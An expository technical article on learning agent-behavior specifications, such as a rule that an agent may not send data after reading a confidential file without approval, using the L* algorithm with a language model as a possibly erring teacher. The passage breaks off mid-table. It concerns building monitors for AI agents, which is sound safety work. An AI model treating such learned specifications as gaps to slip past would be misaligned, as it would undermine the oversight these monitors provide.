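# Learning behavioral specifications from a language model that sometimes answers wrongly

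## How a specification is learned by asking a teacher

A behavioral specification describes which sequences of actions a system may take. Engineers write specifications for network protocols, phone apps and, more recently, AI agents, which are language models that open files, run programs and send messages on a user's behalf. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have also studied how to learn a specification instead of writing it. An algorithm, called the learner, asks questions of a teacher who knows the intended behavior and builds the specification from the answers. Dana Angluin published the best-known such algorithm, L* (read "L star"), in 1987. She proved that it learns exactly the right specification and that the number of questions stays manageable as the specification grows.

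The proof assumes that the teacher is never wrong. In the last few years, researchers have used language models as the teacher, and these sometimes answer wrongly. How much of the guarantee still holds depends on what it covers and which of the teacher's answers each part relies on. Both are easiest to see in the classical case, where the teacher is perfect.

### Allowed traces as a specification

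A trace is a finite sequence of actions, and the simplest kind of specification divides all possible traces into allowed and forbidden ones. *Test4Enforcers* (2020), a paper on testing software that enforces rules on other software, defines a runtime policy this way, as a yes-or-no property of executions. In its Android example, an app that is using the camera when the system pauses it must release the camera. Whether an action is allowed there depends on the actions that came before it. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), which asks when people are justified in relying on an AI system, similarly defines the policy a safeguard enforces as the set of runs in which every step under the system's control was permissible given the history up to that point.

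There is a practical reason to limit a specification to traces. A monitor, a program that checks an AI system's actions against a specification while the system runs, can use only the actions it observes. It cannot check why an agent sent a file. It also cannot check what the file contained, unless someone decided beforehand to treat sending confidential text and sending harmless text as different actions.

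Under the approval rule, an agent that has read a confidential file may not send anything out until it gets approval. We write r for reading a confidential file, a for getting approval and s for sending. The rule allows the traces s and ras but forbids rs. It also forbids ars, because the approval must come after the reading. Working systems have similar rules. *Tether* (2026), a policy engine for agents, tracks the confidentiality level of the material an agent has touched. The agent may write to a destination only if that level is at most "Internal", or no higher than the destination's own level, or if the destination is on a list of workspace paths. This rule has no approval step, but enforcing it also requires remembering what the agent has read.

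Infinitely many traces obey the approval rule, so a usable specification needs a finite description. A finite automaton (DFA, for deterministic finite automaton) is one. It consists of a finite set of states, a list of actions, a starting state, a set of accepting states, and a transition table that gives the next state for every state and action. The automaton reads a trace action by action and accepts it if the last state is an accepting one. For the approval rule three states do the job:

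| State | on r | on a | on s | A trace ending here is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear (start) | holding | clear | clear | allowed |
| holding | holding | clear | violated | allowed |
| violated | violated | violated | violated | forbidden |

On ras the automaton goes from clear to holding and back to clear, then stays there, so it accepts. On rs it ends in violated, which it can never leave.

### Two kinds of question

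The target is the specification that the learner is trying to recover. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) defines the questions that a learner may ask about it, and L* uses two of them. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the target allows a given trace. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete specification and asks whether it equals the target. The teacher answers yes or returns a counterexample, which is a trace on which the two specifications disagree. The teacher may pick any counterexample, and the learner must be able to work with it. For example, if the learner proposes "everything is allowed", the teacher may return rs, ars, or a forty-step trace with one unapproved sending in the middle.

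In exact learning, the learner makes a single final guess at the specification, which must agree with the target on every trace. Approximate learning (PAC, for "probably approximately correct"), which goes back to a 1984 paper by Leslie Valiant, requires less. Under the definition in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025), the learner sees correctly labeled random examples from some fixed distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must end with a specification that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of traces from that same distribution. The definition allows a failure probability of δ because a sample can be unlucky, and an error rate of ε because ruling out every rare corner case might take nearly all the examples in existence.

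Angluin showed that a learner can replace equivalence queries with random samples, but it then meets only the approximate standard of correctness, not the exact one. For a safety rule, the gap between the two standards is large. Suppose that in one of every thousand traces of an agent's ordinary work, the agent sends something without approval. The specification "everything is allowed" is then wrong on a fraction 0.001 of traces, so it counts as approximately correct for any ε of 0.001 or more, even though it misses every violation.

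### L* on the approval rule

The learner records the answers to its membership queries in an observation table. The upper rows are labeled with "kept" traces, which stand for known or suspected states. The lower rows are labeled with one-step extensions, each a kept trace plus one more action. The columns are labeled with suffixes, short continuations that the learner appends to each row's trace to form a query. An entry is 1 if the teacher allows the combined trace and 0 if not.

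At the start, the learner has kept only the empty trace and its only suffix is empty, so it asks about four traces.

| Kind of row | Trace | add nothing |
|---|---|---|
| kept | (empty) | 1 |
| extension | r | 1 |
| extension | a | 1 |
| extension | s | 1 |

Before building an automaton, the learner checks that the table is closed and consistent. The table is closed if the row of every extension matches the row of some kept trace, so that every transition has a target state. It is consistent if any two kept traces with equal rows still have equal rows after the same action is added to both, so that no transition has two targets. This table has both properties because all its rows are the same. It yields an automaton with a single accepting state, which allows every trace. The learner submits this automaton as its first equivalence query, and the teacher returns rs, the shortest counterexample.

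The learner now keeps rs and all its prefixes, which here adds r and rs, and fills in the new rows with six more membership queries.

| Kind of row | Trace | add nothing |
|---|---|---|
| kept | (empty) | 1 |
| kept | r | 1 |
| kept | rs | 0 |
| extension | a | 1 |
| extension | s | 1 |
| extension | rr | 1 |
| extension | ra | 1 |
| extension | rsr | 0 |
| extension | rsa | 0 |
| extension | rss | 0 |

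The counterexample has split the single state in two, one for allowed traces and one for forbidden ones. The table is closed but no longer consistent. The empty trace and r have the same row, but appending s to each gives s, which is allowed, and rs, which is not. An automaton that merged the two would have no definite transition on s. The learner repairs this by adding the suffix s as a new column, which takes seven more queries.

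| Kind of row | Trace | add nothing | add s | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kept | (empty) | 1 | 1 | clear |
| kept | r | 1 | 0 | holding |
| kept | rs | 0 | 0 | violated |
| extension | a | 1 | 1 | clear |
| extension | s | 1 | 1 | clear |
| extension | rr | 1 | 0 | holding |
| extension | ra | 1 | 1 | clear |
| extension | rsr | 0 | 0 | violated |
| extension | rsa | 0 | 0 | violated |
| extension | rss | 0 | 0 | violated |

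The table now has three different rows and is closed and consistent. Each different row becomes a state, and the table gives the transitions. For example, from holding, the action a leads to the row of ra, which is the row of clear. The state names are for human readers, since the learner has only the patterns 11, 10 and 00. The second equivalence query proposes this automaton, and the teacher answers yes. The run took 17 membership queries and two equivalence queries.

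One of the 17 is rsa, in which the approval arrives after the sending. On a literal reading of the rule, the answer is no, because the agent sent something out before it had approval. Someone who has worked in an office where managers routinely sign forms after the fact might well say yes. The learner will ask about such a trace even if the rule's author never considered it.

### Why the method works

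If two traces lead the target's automaton to the same state, no suffix added to both can distinguish them, because the automaton behaves the same way from that point on. In the approval rule, r and rr behave alike under every suffix, but the suffix s distinguishes r from ra. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, if we group together all traces that no suffix can distinguish, the number of groups equals n, the number of states in the smallest automaton for the target. For the approval rule, n is 3.

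The theorem also shows what the method cannot learn. Suppose a rule allows the agent to send once for each approval, written a. After the traces a, aa and aaa, the agent may send one, two and three times respectively, so some continuation distinguishes any two of these traces. The same is true of every longer run of approvals. No finite automaton can therefore express the rule, and a learner that tried to recover it would receive longer and longer counterexamples forever.

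In the finite case, two traces with different rows in the table must lead to different states of the target, so the table can never have more than n different rows. Each counterexample increases the number of different rows by at least one. Angluin proves this using the fact that the automaton built from a closed and consistent table agrees with every entry. Any automaton that also agrees with every entry but accepts a different set of traces has more states. The learner's next proposal agrees with all the old entries and classifies the counterexample correctly, which the previous proposal did not, so it accepts a different set of traces and must have more states. The number of different rows starts at one, rises with each counterexample and cannot exceed n, so there are at most n − 1 counterexamples and at most n equivalence queries. The proposal that the teacher finally confirms is correct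 because the teacher is truthful, and it is the smallest correct automaton because it has at most n states.

In the proof, membership answers let the learner make progress, but the correctness of the result follows from the teacher's final acceptance. Wissmann (2026) remarks in *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* that correctness needs no separate argument, since the game can end only when the teacher accepts.

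The size of the table limits the number of membership queries. Let k be the number of actions and m the length of the longest counterexample. Each new column separates two rows that had been equal, so there are at most n columns. The learner keeps at most n + m(n − 1) traces: the initial one, up to n − 1 added to close the table, and up to m for each of at most n − 1 counterexamples. Each kept trace adds k extensions, so the table has at most (k + 1) · (n + m(n − 1)) · n entries. For the approval rule, this bound is 84, and the learner needed 17 queries. For large targets, the bound grows as k·m·n², as given in the survey *Model Learning* (2019).

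Later versions of the algorithm use counterexamples more efficiently. An Oxford lecture note, *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, explains how. The learner replaces the first few actions of a counterexample with the kept trace that stands for the state the proposal has reached at that point. The teacher's verdict is unchanged if the learner replaces nothing and flips if it replaces everything, so a binary search can find the step where the verdict flips with about log₂ m questions. The learner then needs to add only one trace and one suffix, and the bound falls to about (k + 1)·n² + n·log₂ m.

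Counterexamples can greatly reduce the number of questions a learner needs. Suppose a rule over two actions allows exactly one trace, of length 20. Its automaton has only 22 states, but a teacher who answers every wrong proposal with just "no" can force the learner to ask 2²⁰ − 1 questions, over a million, because each answer rules out at most one candidate. Angluin proved this in 1988. If the teacher gives counterexamples, the learner can propose that nothing is allowed, and the teacher must return the one allowed trace.

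### What computers have checked

For almost forty years these proofs existed only on paper, until Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026) gave the first machine-checked proof of the classical algorithm in *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean*. Lean is both a programming language and a proof checker, so the theorems apply to the program that runs. Their version separates requirements on the teacher that textbooks tend to combine. If the membership answers describe a set of traces that some finite automaton accepts, and if every counterexample is genuine, then the learner stops, and its automaton is never larger than the smallest correct one. For the result to be correct, the teacher must also be complete, meaning it confirms a proposal only when the proposal is right. If the teacher overlooks a difference, the run ends too early, with too few states, and in the case of the approval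 rule the learner could stop at "everything is allowed".

The Lean proof does not bound the number of queries. Wissmann proved a bound in Agda, another proof checker, for L#, a newer relative of L* that learns Mealy machines, which give an output at each step. L# needs at most (k + 1)·n·(n + 1) + (n + 1)·⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1 queries, counting both kinds. Wissmann also proved in Agda that no learner can succeed with polynomially many queries when the teacher withholds counterexamples. The query bound for L* itself has been proved only on paper, and Wissmann lists a machine-checked proof as future work.

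Neither formalization accounts for a teacher who makes mistakes. The Lean version defines the target as the set of traces to which the teacher says yes. Approving rsa is therefore not an error under that definition. It makes the target a different rule, and the theorem guarantees that the learner will find that rule. Wissmann's bound counts the questions until the teacher either accepts a candidate or has given answers that contradict it, so one false answer rules out the true target. Machine checking gives strong assurance that the theorems are correct, but they are about whatever the teacher's answers describe, which may not be the intended rule.

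### Why a language model is an attractive teacher

In most applications of L* so far, membership queries could be answered by running an existing system. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (Fica and Otop, 2025) mentions smartcards and network protocols such as TCP and SSH, where a program runs the system and observes its behavior. No such system exists for the approval rule. There is only a sentence in a policy document, and the goal is to turn it into something a monitor can run. Somebody has to read the sentence and the trace and judge whether the trace follows the rule.

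A person can answer membership queries. In 1988, Angluin already thought it reasonable to ask a domain expert to classify individual cases, though not to expect correct answers to equivalence queries. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) makes the same distinction. Its teacher is a non-expert user who labels traces and gives hints in ordinary language, but does not judge whether a finished specification is right. The difficulty is the number of questions a person would have to answer. Learning a rule with 20 states, 10 actions and counterexamples of up to 20 steps can require 88,000 membership answers with the 1987 algorithm, and about 4,500 even with the binary search. Those are worst cases, but even a tenth of the smaller figure would mean a tedious week for whoever wrote the policy.

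A language model can answer thousands of questions about the same sentence, and *L\*LM* (2024) calls language models a natural approximation of a membership oracle. Its program queries the model about whether a given trace is a positive example and restricts the final answer to yes, no or unsure. It stores each reply so that the learner never gets two different answers about one trace. *CEDAR* (2026) uses a language model in this role for instructions to embodied agents such as robots, but drops the assumption that the model is a perfect oracle. It tests each proposed automaton by acting on it. If the automaton accepts a course of action that fails to reach the goal, that course of action becomes the counterexample. This works for a robot that is learning a skill, where a failed attempt takes some time, but testing the approval rule this way would mean letting an agent send the confidential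 file and seeing whether anyone objects.

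## Kinds of wrong answer, and when asking again helps

Suppose that in the run on the approval rule, the teacher answers 16 of the 17 membership queries correctly and gets one wrong.

### One lie about one trace

The wrong answer concerns ras. The agent read a confidential file, got approval and sent something, and the teacher says that this is forbidden. The query comes up late in the run, when the learner fills in the column for the suffix s. With the correct answer, the row of ra is 11, the same as the row of clear. With the wrong answer it is 10, the row of holding. The table is still closed and consistent, so the learner proposes this automaton:

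| State | on r | on a | on s |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear (start) | holding | clear | clear |
| holding | holding | holding (should be clear) | violated |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

Approval now never lifts the ban, so an agent that has read a confidential file may never send anything again. The teacher's one wrong answer makes the proposal wrong about infinitely many traces, because the learner used that answer to decide where a transition goes. Wrongly allowing a trace can spread errors in the same way. If the teacher had instead allowed rrs, in which the agent reads two confidential files and sends without approval, the second read would have lifted the ban.

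A teacher who answers equivalence queries correctly will reject the proposal and return ras, the shortest counterexample. But the learner's table already records the answer no for ras. If the learner keeps that answer, its next proposal has five states and still forbids ras, since L* always builds an automaton that agrees with every table entry. The teacher returns ras again. The trace and all its prefixes are already in the table, so the table doesn't change and the exchange repeats forever. Other counterexamples could take the learner at most to a seven-state automaton that follows the approval rule everywhere except on ras, which would then be the only counterexample left.

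Ferreira, Henry and colleagues (2023), in *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning*, call this a conflict, meaning that no model of the kind the learner is looking for can fit both the new answer and an earlier one. The learner could resolve it by overwriting the stored answer, if it has reason to trust counterexamples more than membership answers. Without the counterexample there might have been no conflict, because any finite list of yes-or-no answers about different traces fits some automaton. Under the approval rule, a violation can never be undone, so if ras is forbidden, rass must be forbidden too, but the teacher allows rass. A learner that knew in advance that violations are permanent could tell that one of these two answers is wrong, though not which.

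### Small error rates over a whole run

If a wrong entry is never corrected, the final specification is wrong on at least that trace, so plain L* can give an exact result only if every answer in the run is correct. *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query* (Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez, 2026) reports an average of 44 to 46 language model calls per automaton with its simplest prompt, so 50 queries is a realistic length for a small target. If each answer independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of no errors in 50 queries is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. At a 1% error rate, it is about 61%.

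Learning a larger rule requires a much more accurate teacher. The rule with 20 states and 10 actions can take 4,500 queries, so a 50% chance of a run without errors requires an error rate of about one in 6,500. This assumes that errors are independent, which may not be true in practice. If they cluster, for instance on long traces, more runs will have no errors and the remaining runs will have several.

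### What kind of error it is

The error rate alone does not determine what a learner can still achieve. The 2017 survey *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* lists nine models of an unreliable teacher, each in a persistent and a non-persistent version.

When a teacher admits that it does not know an answer, this omission deprives the learner of information but does not mislead it. Angluin and Slonim (1994), in *Randomly Fallible Teachers*, showed that a learner can still recover a certain class of logical formulas exactly, with high probability, when half of its membership queries get the reply "I don't know". An error is harder to handle because it looks like any other answer. A learner that can handle errors can also handle omissions by replacing each "I don't know" with a guess.

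The best answer to some queries is "don't know". Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, recount an attempt to train a recognizer of handwritten digits by putting the learner's queries to people. The learner tended to ask about blurs midway between a 5 and a 7, people answered inconsistently, and the attempt failed. The trace rsa, where approval comes after the fact, is similarly ambiguous. In *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher (Technical Report)* (2026), the teacher has a set of acceptable targets in mind and answers "don't know" when some of them accept the trace and others reject it. The teacher can also state implications between traces. Whoever wrote the approval rule may not have decided whether late approval counts, but can still say that if rsa is allowed, then rrsa is too. The learner succeeds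 when it finds any one of the acceptable targets.

Errors also differ in whether they persist. Asking about the same trace again may bring the right answer if the teacher errs independently each time, but it will not help if the error is persistent.

Error models also differ in which traces the errors fall on. In a random model, chance decides. In a malicious model, the errors fall wherever they harm the learner most. A guarantee against malicious errors is useful even when no one intends harm, because it holds wherever the errors fall, but learners can tolerate far fewer malicious errors than random ones. Angluin and Slonim acknowledged that uniformly random failures are unrealistic, and that a teacher is more likely to be unsure near the border of a concept, but they found random failures much easier to analyze. Language models probably fit neither extreme well. For example, a language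 model that treats late approval as good enough will make a patterned error, answering wrongly on rsa, rrsa and every similar trace.

A guarantee may assume a fixed maximum number of errors or a constant error rate. At a constant rate, the expected number of errors grows with the length of the run, so a 1% rate means 45 expected errors in 4,500 queries. A limit on the rate can apply to the run as a whole or at every point in it. With a 10% limit and 100 answers, the first ten may all be wrong in the first case, but at most one of them in the second. This matters a lot for L*, because it builds its first states from the early answers.

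The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam posed the classic puzzle about a fixed number of errors. Someone thinks of a number between one and a million. If they answer honestly, 20 yes-or-no questions are enough to find it. Ulam asked how many are needed if they may lie once. With q questions, each number can produce q + 1 different sequences of answers, one without a lie and one for each place where the lie could fall. The sequences for different numbers must not overlap, so 2^q has to be at least (q + 1) times a million, which requires at least 25 questions. Asking every question twice, and a third time after a disagreement, would take up to 41. Repetition works here, but carefully chosen questions can find the number with fewer.

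Finally, the teacher may answer membership queries wrongly, equivalence queries wrongly, or both. Angluin and Slonim, and later Angluin and colleagues, assumed that equivalence answers are correct. This is a strong assumption when one language model gives both kinds of answer. If the model treats the ban as still in force after approval, it would accept the faulty automaton above, and the run would end.

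The definition of success also depends on the kind of error. Under the 2017 survey's definition for persistent errors, a result is correct if it agrees with the target on every trace except those where the teacher erred or gave no answer. The seven-state automaton that is wrong only about ras would meet this definition, but it fails the one used by Angluin and colleagues, who require agreement on every trace when the teacher makes errors.

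### Repetition against fresh errors

If errors are fresh, meaning that each answer is wrong with some probability independently of all earlier answers, asking each query many times and taking the majority answer can restore nearly the whole classical guarantee. Sakakibara (1991) studied a teacher with this kind of error in *On learning from queries and counterexamples in the presence of noise*.

Let p be the probability of a wrong answer, with p below 1/2, and let R be the number of repeats. The majority can be wrong only if at least half the answers are, so the share of wrong answers must exceed its expected value p by at least 1/2 − p. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent trials strays from its expectation, bounds the probability of this by exp(−2R(1/2 − p)²). To bring it down to a chosen level β, it is enough to take

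R ≥ ln(1/β) / (2(1/2 − p)²).

For p = 0.2 and β = 0.001, this gives 6.91/0.18, or 39 repeats after rounding up. The formula overestimates the number needed. A sharper bound in *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing via Noisy Binary Search* (2021) gives 31, and adding up the binomial probabilities shows that 21 are enough. Reducing β adds few repeats because it enters through a logarithm, but the number of repeats grows rapidly as p approaches 1/2. For the same β, the formula gives 346 repeats at p = 0.4 and 1,382 at p = 0.45.

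A run needs every majority answer to be right. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) uses a union bound for this. The probability that at least one of N majority answers is wrong is at most N times β. For a run of 50 queries and a total failure probability of 1%, β must be 0.0002. At p = 0.2, this takes 48 repeats per query, or 2,400 calls in all. Under the same limit, a run of 4,500 queries takes 73 repeats per query, or about 330,000 calls. With probability 99%, the learner then receives the same membership answers a perfect teacher would give. If the equivalence answers are also correct, all the proofs about L* apply again.

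In practice nobody knows p, and Ferreira and colleagues describe how engineers guess the number of repeats. If they choose too few, an error reaches the learner; with too many, the computation runs out of time. Their system stores all observations outside the learner. When answers conflict, it can keep the most recent or the most frequent one, and it restarts the learner from the revised store without asking everything again. In experiments with random noise, this raised the success rate from 79.5% to 95.5%.

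Asking again helps only if the repeated answers are independent. Angluin and colleagues mention a robot that maps its surroundings with faulty sensors. It gets an independent reading only after it moves, when it may no longer be in the same place. With a language model, the learner can repeat the question in a new conversation. If it asks again in the same conversation, the model's input includes its earlier answer, so the two answers are not independent.

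### Why the majority can converge to the wrong answer

The calculation relied on p being below 1/2 for every query, not just on average. Chen and colleagues base their definition of a persistent error on this point. Let π be the complete prompt that asks a language model about a trace, and let p*(π) be the probability that the model answers π correctly. The prompt exhibits a persistent error if p*(π) < 1/2, which means that the model gives the wrong answer more often than the right one.

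Repeating a prompt π makes the majority answer less reliable when the probability p*(π) of a correct reply is below 1/2. By the law of large numbers, the share of correct answers approaches p*(π) as the number of repeats grows, so the probability that the majority is wrong approaches 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority of R answers is correct with probability at most exp(−2R(1/2 − p*(π))²). Suppose a model wrongly says in 70% of its replies that ras is forbidden. A single reply is correct with probability 30%, but the majority of 39 replies is correct with probability below 5%.

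This definition is wider than the one from the 1990s, under which a persistent teacher gives the same answer every time. Under this one, a model can be persistently wrong even if its answers to the same question vary, as Chen and colleagues observed when they asked GPT-4o-mini which binary numbers are divisible by three.

An overall error rate doesn't show whether a teacher's errors are random or persistent. On a first pass through a list of traces, a teacher who errs with probability 5% on every request has the same expected score as one who is always wrong about the same 5% of traces and always right about the rest. On a second pass, the first teacher contradicts itself on 9.5% of the traces on average, and the second never does. A majority vote over repeated answers can correct the first teacher's errors but not the second's. Agreement between repeated answers is therefore evidence about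 how much a model varies, but very weak evidence that it is right. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) makes the same distinction for learning from tests in general. Independent repeats effectively reduce a noisy problem to a noise-free one, while persistent noise requires other methods.

### Caches and changed prompts

A learner can also make errors persistent by caching. Most implementations store past answers in a cache and check it before asking again. This saves L* from repeating queries, since the final table for the approval rule has 20 entries but only 17 different traces. The trace rs, for example, appears both as a kept trace and as r followed by the suffix s. But a learner with a cache reuses the first reply for the rest of the run, so a fresh error that the next request would probably have corrected becomes permanent. Taking a majority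 before storing the answer makes this much rarer. At p = 0.2, a learner that stores the first reply keeps a wrong answer for one trace in five, while a learner that stores the majority of 21 replies does so for about one in a thousand.

Some caches can apply one wrong answer to several traces. Fica and Otop let the user supply rewriting rules that make certain traces equivalent, and their cache stores one answer for each group of equivalent traces. If a rule treats reading two files in a row as equivalent to reading one, a wrong answer about rrs is also stored for rs.

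Angluin and colleagues point out that any algorithm that tolerates persistent errors can also handle fresh ones, because it can cache the first answer to each question and never ask that question again.

Changing the prompt creates a new query. Chen and colleagues define a query to include the instructions, the wording of the rule, any examples and the trace, so a new wording is a new π with its own p*, even if the trace is the same. The change may fix a persistent error or introduce one. Asking the model to check its own reasoning also creates a new query, since the prompt then contains the earlier reply. A vote over many wordings converges to the answer that is more frequent across them, but no theorem guarantees that this answer is correct. The same caution applies to a vote among different models. For example, if the policy states only that sending "requires approval", every prompt that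 quotes the sentence leaves open whether approval may come afterwards, and the answers about rsa may all be wrong.

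## Maliciously placed errors when counterexamples can be trusted

If a teacher always gives the same wrong answer about ras, asking again won't reveal the error, so the learner has to find it some other way. In exact learning, it can use equivalence queries. Angluin and colleagues proved that if the answers to these are correct, a learner can still recover a finite automaton exactly, even when an adversary decides which membership queries get wrong answers. The work required is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the target, the length of the counterexamples and the amount of error.

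### What the adversary may do

The proof concerns two weakened kinds of membership query. The answer to a limited membership query is either correct or "don't know". The answer to a malicious membership query is always yes or no, but it may be a lie, which here means a wrong answer, whatever its cause. Both kinds of failure are persistent.

The adversary may spoil any set of traces, as long as the number of traces plus the sum of their lengths is at most a budget L. A lie about ras uses 1 + 3 = 4 units, and lies about both ras and rrs use 8. The budget includes length because an automaton needs more states to single out a long trace than a short one. We write ℓ for the number of spoiled traces. With L = 0, the teacher is perfect, as L* assumes.

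For omissions, Angluin and colleagues consider both a strict standard, which requires agreement on every trace, and a lenient one, which lets the result classify the unanswered traces either way. The choice makes little difference to the amount of work. A learner built for the lenient standard can meet the strict one by starting over whenever a counterexample reveals the classification of a trace that the teacher had left unanswered, which multiplies the work by about ℓ.

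Without trustworthy equivalence answers, lies would make exact learning impossible. A teacher who has the approval rule in mind and lies about ras gives the same membership answers as an honest teacher whose rule makes an exception for ras, so no number of membership queries can distinguish them.

### Starting over when a lie comes to light

The algorithm, LearnAnyway, runs an ordinary learner, such as L*, and intercepts the learner's questions. It keeps a list of counterexamples with their correct answers and a list of the teacher's membership answers.

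1. When L* wants to ask about a trace, LearnAnyway first looks in the list of counterexamples. If the trace is there, L* gets that answer and the teacher is never asked. Otherwise the question goes to the teacher, and the reply goes on the second list.
2. When L* makes a proposal, LearnAnyway passes it on as an equivalence query. If the teacher confirms it, the run is over. If not, the counterexample goes on the first list. Its correct answer is the opposite of the proposal's.
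3. If the second list has the wrong answer for that same trace, the teacher has lied. LearnAnyway then deletes the second list, keeps the first and restarts L* from an empty table.

With the approval rule and a teacher who lies only about ras, L* first proposes "everything is allowed" and gets rs back as a counterexample, which LearnAnyway records as forbidden. After 16 membership queries (one fewer than before, since the answer for rs is already known), L* proposes the faulty automaton in which approval never lifts the ban. The teacher returns ras. The proposal forbids ras, so the correct answer is "allowed", but the second list has it as forbidden, so L* starts again. This time it takes the answers for both rs and ras from the list of counterexamples, the row of ra is 11, and the second proposal is correct.

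The two runs together take 31 membership queries and four equivalence queries, compared with 17 and two for an honest teacher. All 15 membership queries in the second run repeat queries from the first. Because the answers are persistent, a program could safely reuse them and skip these 15 queries.

The false answer was discovered quickly because the teacher returned ras itself as the counterexample. It could have returned raas, in which the agent gets approval twice before sending. L* had never queried raas, so this counterexample would not have contradicted the list, and L* would have continued with the false answer still in its table.

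### Why this always ends

LearnAnyway restarts only when a counterexample contradicts an answer the teacher gave, and it never queries the teacher about that trace again, so each restart eliminates one lie. After at most ℓ restarts, no lies remain, and L* finishes as it would with a teacher that never lies. Since ℓ is at most L, L* runs at most L + 1 times.

The count is useful only if every run eventually finishes or exposes a wrong answer, which plain L* failed to do when it kept receiving ras. To rule this out for LearnAnyway, we start with the traces that the teacher has answered wrongly about so far in the current run. None of them can be on the list of counterexamples. If a trace had already been on the list, LearnAnyway would not have queried the teacher about it, and if it had been added later, the run would have ended then. So all the information L* has received fits a single specification,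 the distorted target, which is the target with its verdict reversed on exactly those traces.

Until a counterexample exposes a lie, L* receives answers that an honest teacher could give if the distorted target were the true one. The ordinary guarantee for L* therefore applies, and L* must propose the distorted target within a bounded number of queries unless a lie is exposed first. The real teacher has to reject this proposal. The proposal differs from the true target only on traces the teacher lied about, so the counterexample must be one of them, and the run ends. In the example with raas, L* would eventually propose the seven-state automaton that is wrong only about ras, and the teacher could return only ras as a counterexample.

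The argument requires L* to be able to learn the distorted target, so that target must belong to the class of specifications L* can handle and must not be much larger than the true one. Angluin and colleagues call a class with this property "polynomially closed under finite exceptions". The class of finite automata has this property. An automaton with n states can handle exceptions if it gets one extra state for each prefix of an exceptional trace, including the empty prefix. The new automaton moves through the extra states while the input so far is a prefix of some exception, and returns to the original states once it isn't. It has at most n + L states, which is 3 + 4 = 7 for the approval rule and ras.

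LearnAnyway never uses the value of L, so nobody has to estimate in advance how often the teacher will lie, but the number of queries does depend on L. The earlier rule with 20 states and 10 actions needs at most about 4,500 membership queries with an honest teacher. If the teacher lies about ten traces of 20 steps each, L is 210. The first distorted target can then have 230 states, and learning it can take about 580,000 queries. Each restart removes one lie and up to 21 states. The bound for all eleven runs is about 2.4 million membership queries, more than 500 times the bound with an honest teacher, and 1,375 equivalence queries. Reusing saved answers would reduce the number of membership queries, and typical runs should need far fewer than the bound.

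### Classes in which a few failures cost a great deal

For a class that is not closed under exceptions, the obvious way to handle omissions is to try both answers. Whenever the teacher says "don't know", the learner splits into two copies, one assuming yes and the other no, so one copy always guesses right. If learning from an honest teacher takes q queries, Angluin and colleagues show that the copies together need at most 2^ℓ(q − ℓ + 1) + ℓ − 1 queries.

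They also constructed a class for which no learner can do much better. A target in this class is like a single marked file in one of 1,024 cabinets of 11 files each, together with the cabinet's number, written as ten binary digits that the learner can query one by one. With an honest teacher, the learner reads the ten digits and then checks ten files in the right cabinet, for a total of 20 queries. If none of the ten is marked, the eleventh is. If the teacher answers "don't know" to all ten digits, the learner has to search every cabinet. Equivalence queries don't speed up the search, because the teacher can answer each wrong proposal with the one file it named, which eliminates only that file. The learner may need 11,263 queries, ten fewer than the upper bound for the method of trying both answers.

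This lower bound assumes that the learner may propose only members of the class. If it could propose any set, it could rule out many files at once. Angluin and colleagues cite an earlier result by Auer and Long, which implies that the learner would then no longer need exponentially many queries.

Random omissions can also do this kind of damage. Simon, in *How Many Missing Answers can be Tolerated by Query Learners?*, found a class in which trying every pattern of answers is still close to the best possible method when omissions are random. In another class, membership queries become useless even though the teacher leaves only a small fraction of them unanswered. Automata are again easier to learn. Bshouty and Owshanko (2001), in *Learning Regular Sets with an Incomplete Membership Oracle*, gave an efficient algorithm for the case where a random part of the membership answers is missing and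 the equivalence answers are reliable.

A learner can need far more queries to cope with lies than with omissions. Suppose ten of 1,024 employees hold a key, and a register has one entry for every possible group of ten. The target consists of the ten keyholders and the register entry for their group. If the teacher omits ten answers, the learner can ask about all 1,024 employees and then try up to 2¹⁰ ways of filling the gaps, so about 2,000 queries are enough. A lying teacher can answer no to every membership query with at most eleven lies, and the answers then contain no information. When the learner proposes a group, the teacher returns that group's register entry as the counterexample, which rules out only one of more than 3 × 10²³ possible groups.

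Both classes are artificial, and the resources needed to learn them with omissions already grow exponentially with ℓ. The paper therefore left open whether any class is learnable in polynomial time with omissions but not with lies.

### Rules made of conditions

The requirements are much more moderate for monotone DNF formulas, a class that resembles many real alert rules. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is a list of alternatives, called terms, joined by "or". Each term is a set of conditions joined by "and", and the formula is monotone if no condition contains a "not". For example, "Alert if the file is confidential and the recipient is external, or if the message contains a password" has three features and two terms. Such a formula judges a single message by its features, whereas an automaton judges a sequence of actions.

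Monotone formulas are not closed under exceptions. Under a monotone rule, adding a feature to a message can never cancel an alert, so a rule that makes an exception for one message in the middle is no longer monotone. Angluin and colleagues therefore gave a separate algorithm that uses monotonicity. If a counterexample shows that a message must trigger the alert, every message with those features and more must trigger it too. If it shows that a message must not trigger the alert, no message with only some of those features may trigger it either. One trustworthy counterexample can therefore override the teacher's answers on many messages.

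The learner starts with a formula that never raises an alert. When it gets a counterexample that should have raised one, it removes features one at a time as long as the teacher says the alert remains, then adds the remaining features to the formula as a new term. If the teacher lies, this term can be wrong. A later counterexample will then show an alert where there should be none, and the learner deletes every term that raised it. The deleted terms can't come back, because the counterexample now overrides the teacher's answers about them.

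The table gives the bounds for n features, m terms and ℓ failures. The last column shows their values for n = 20, m = 5 and ℓ = 3.

| Failures | Equivalence queries | Membership queries | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| omissions, lenient standard | m + 1 | n(m + ℓ) | 6 and 160 |
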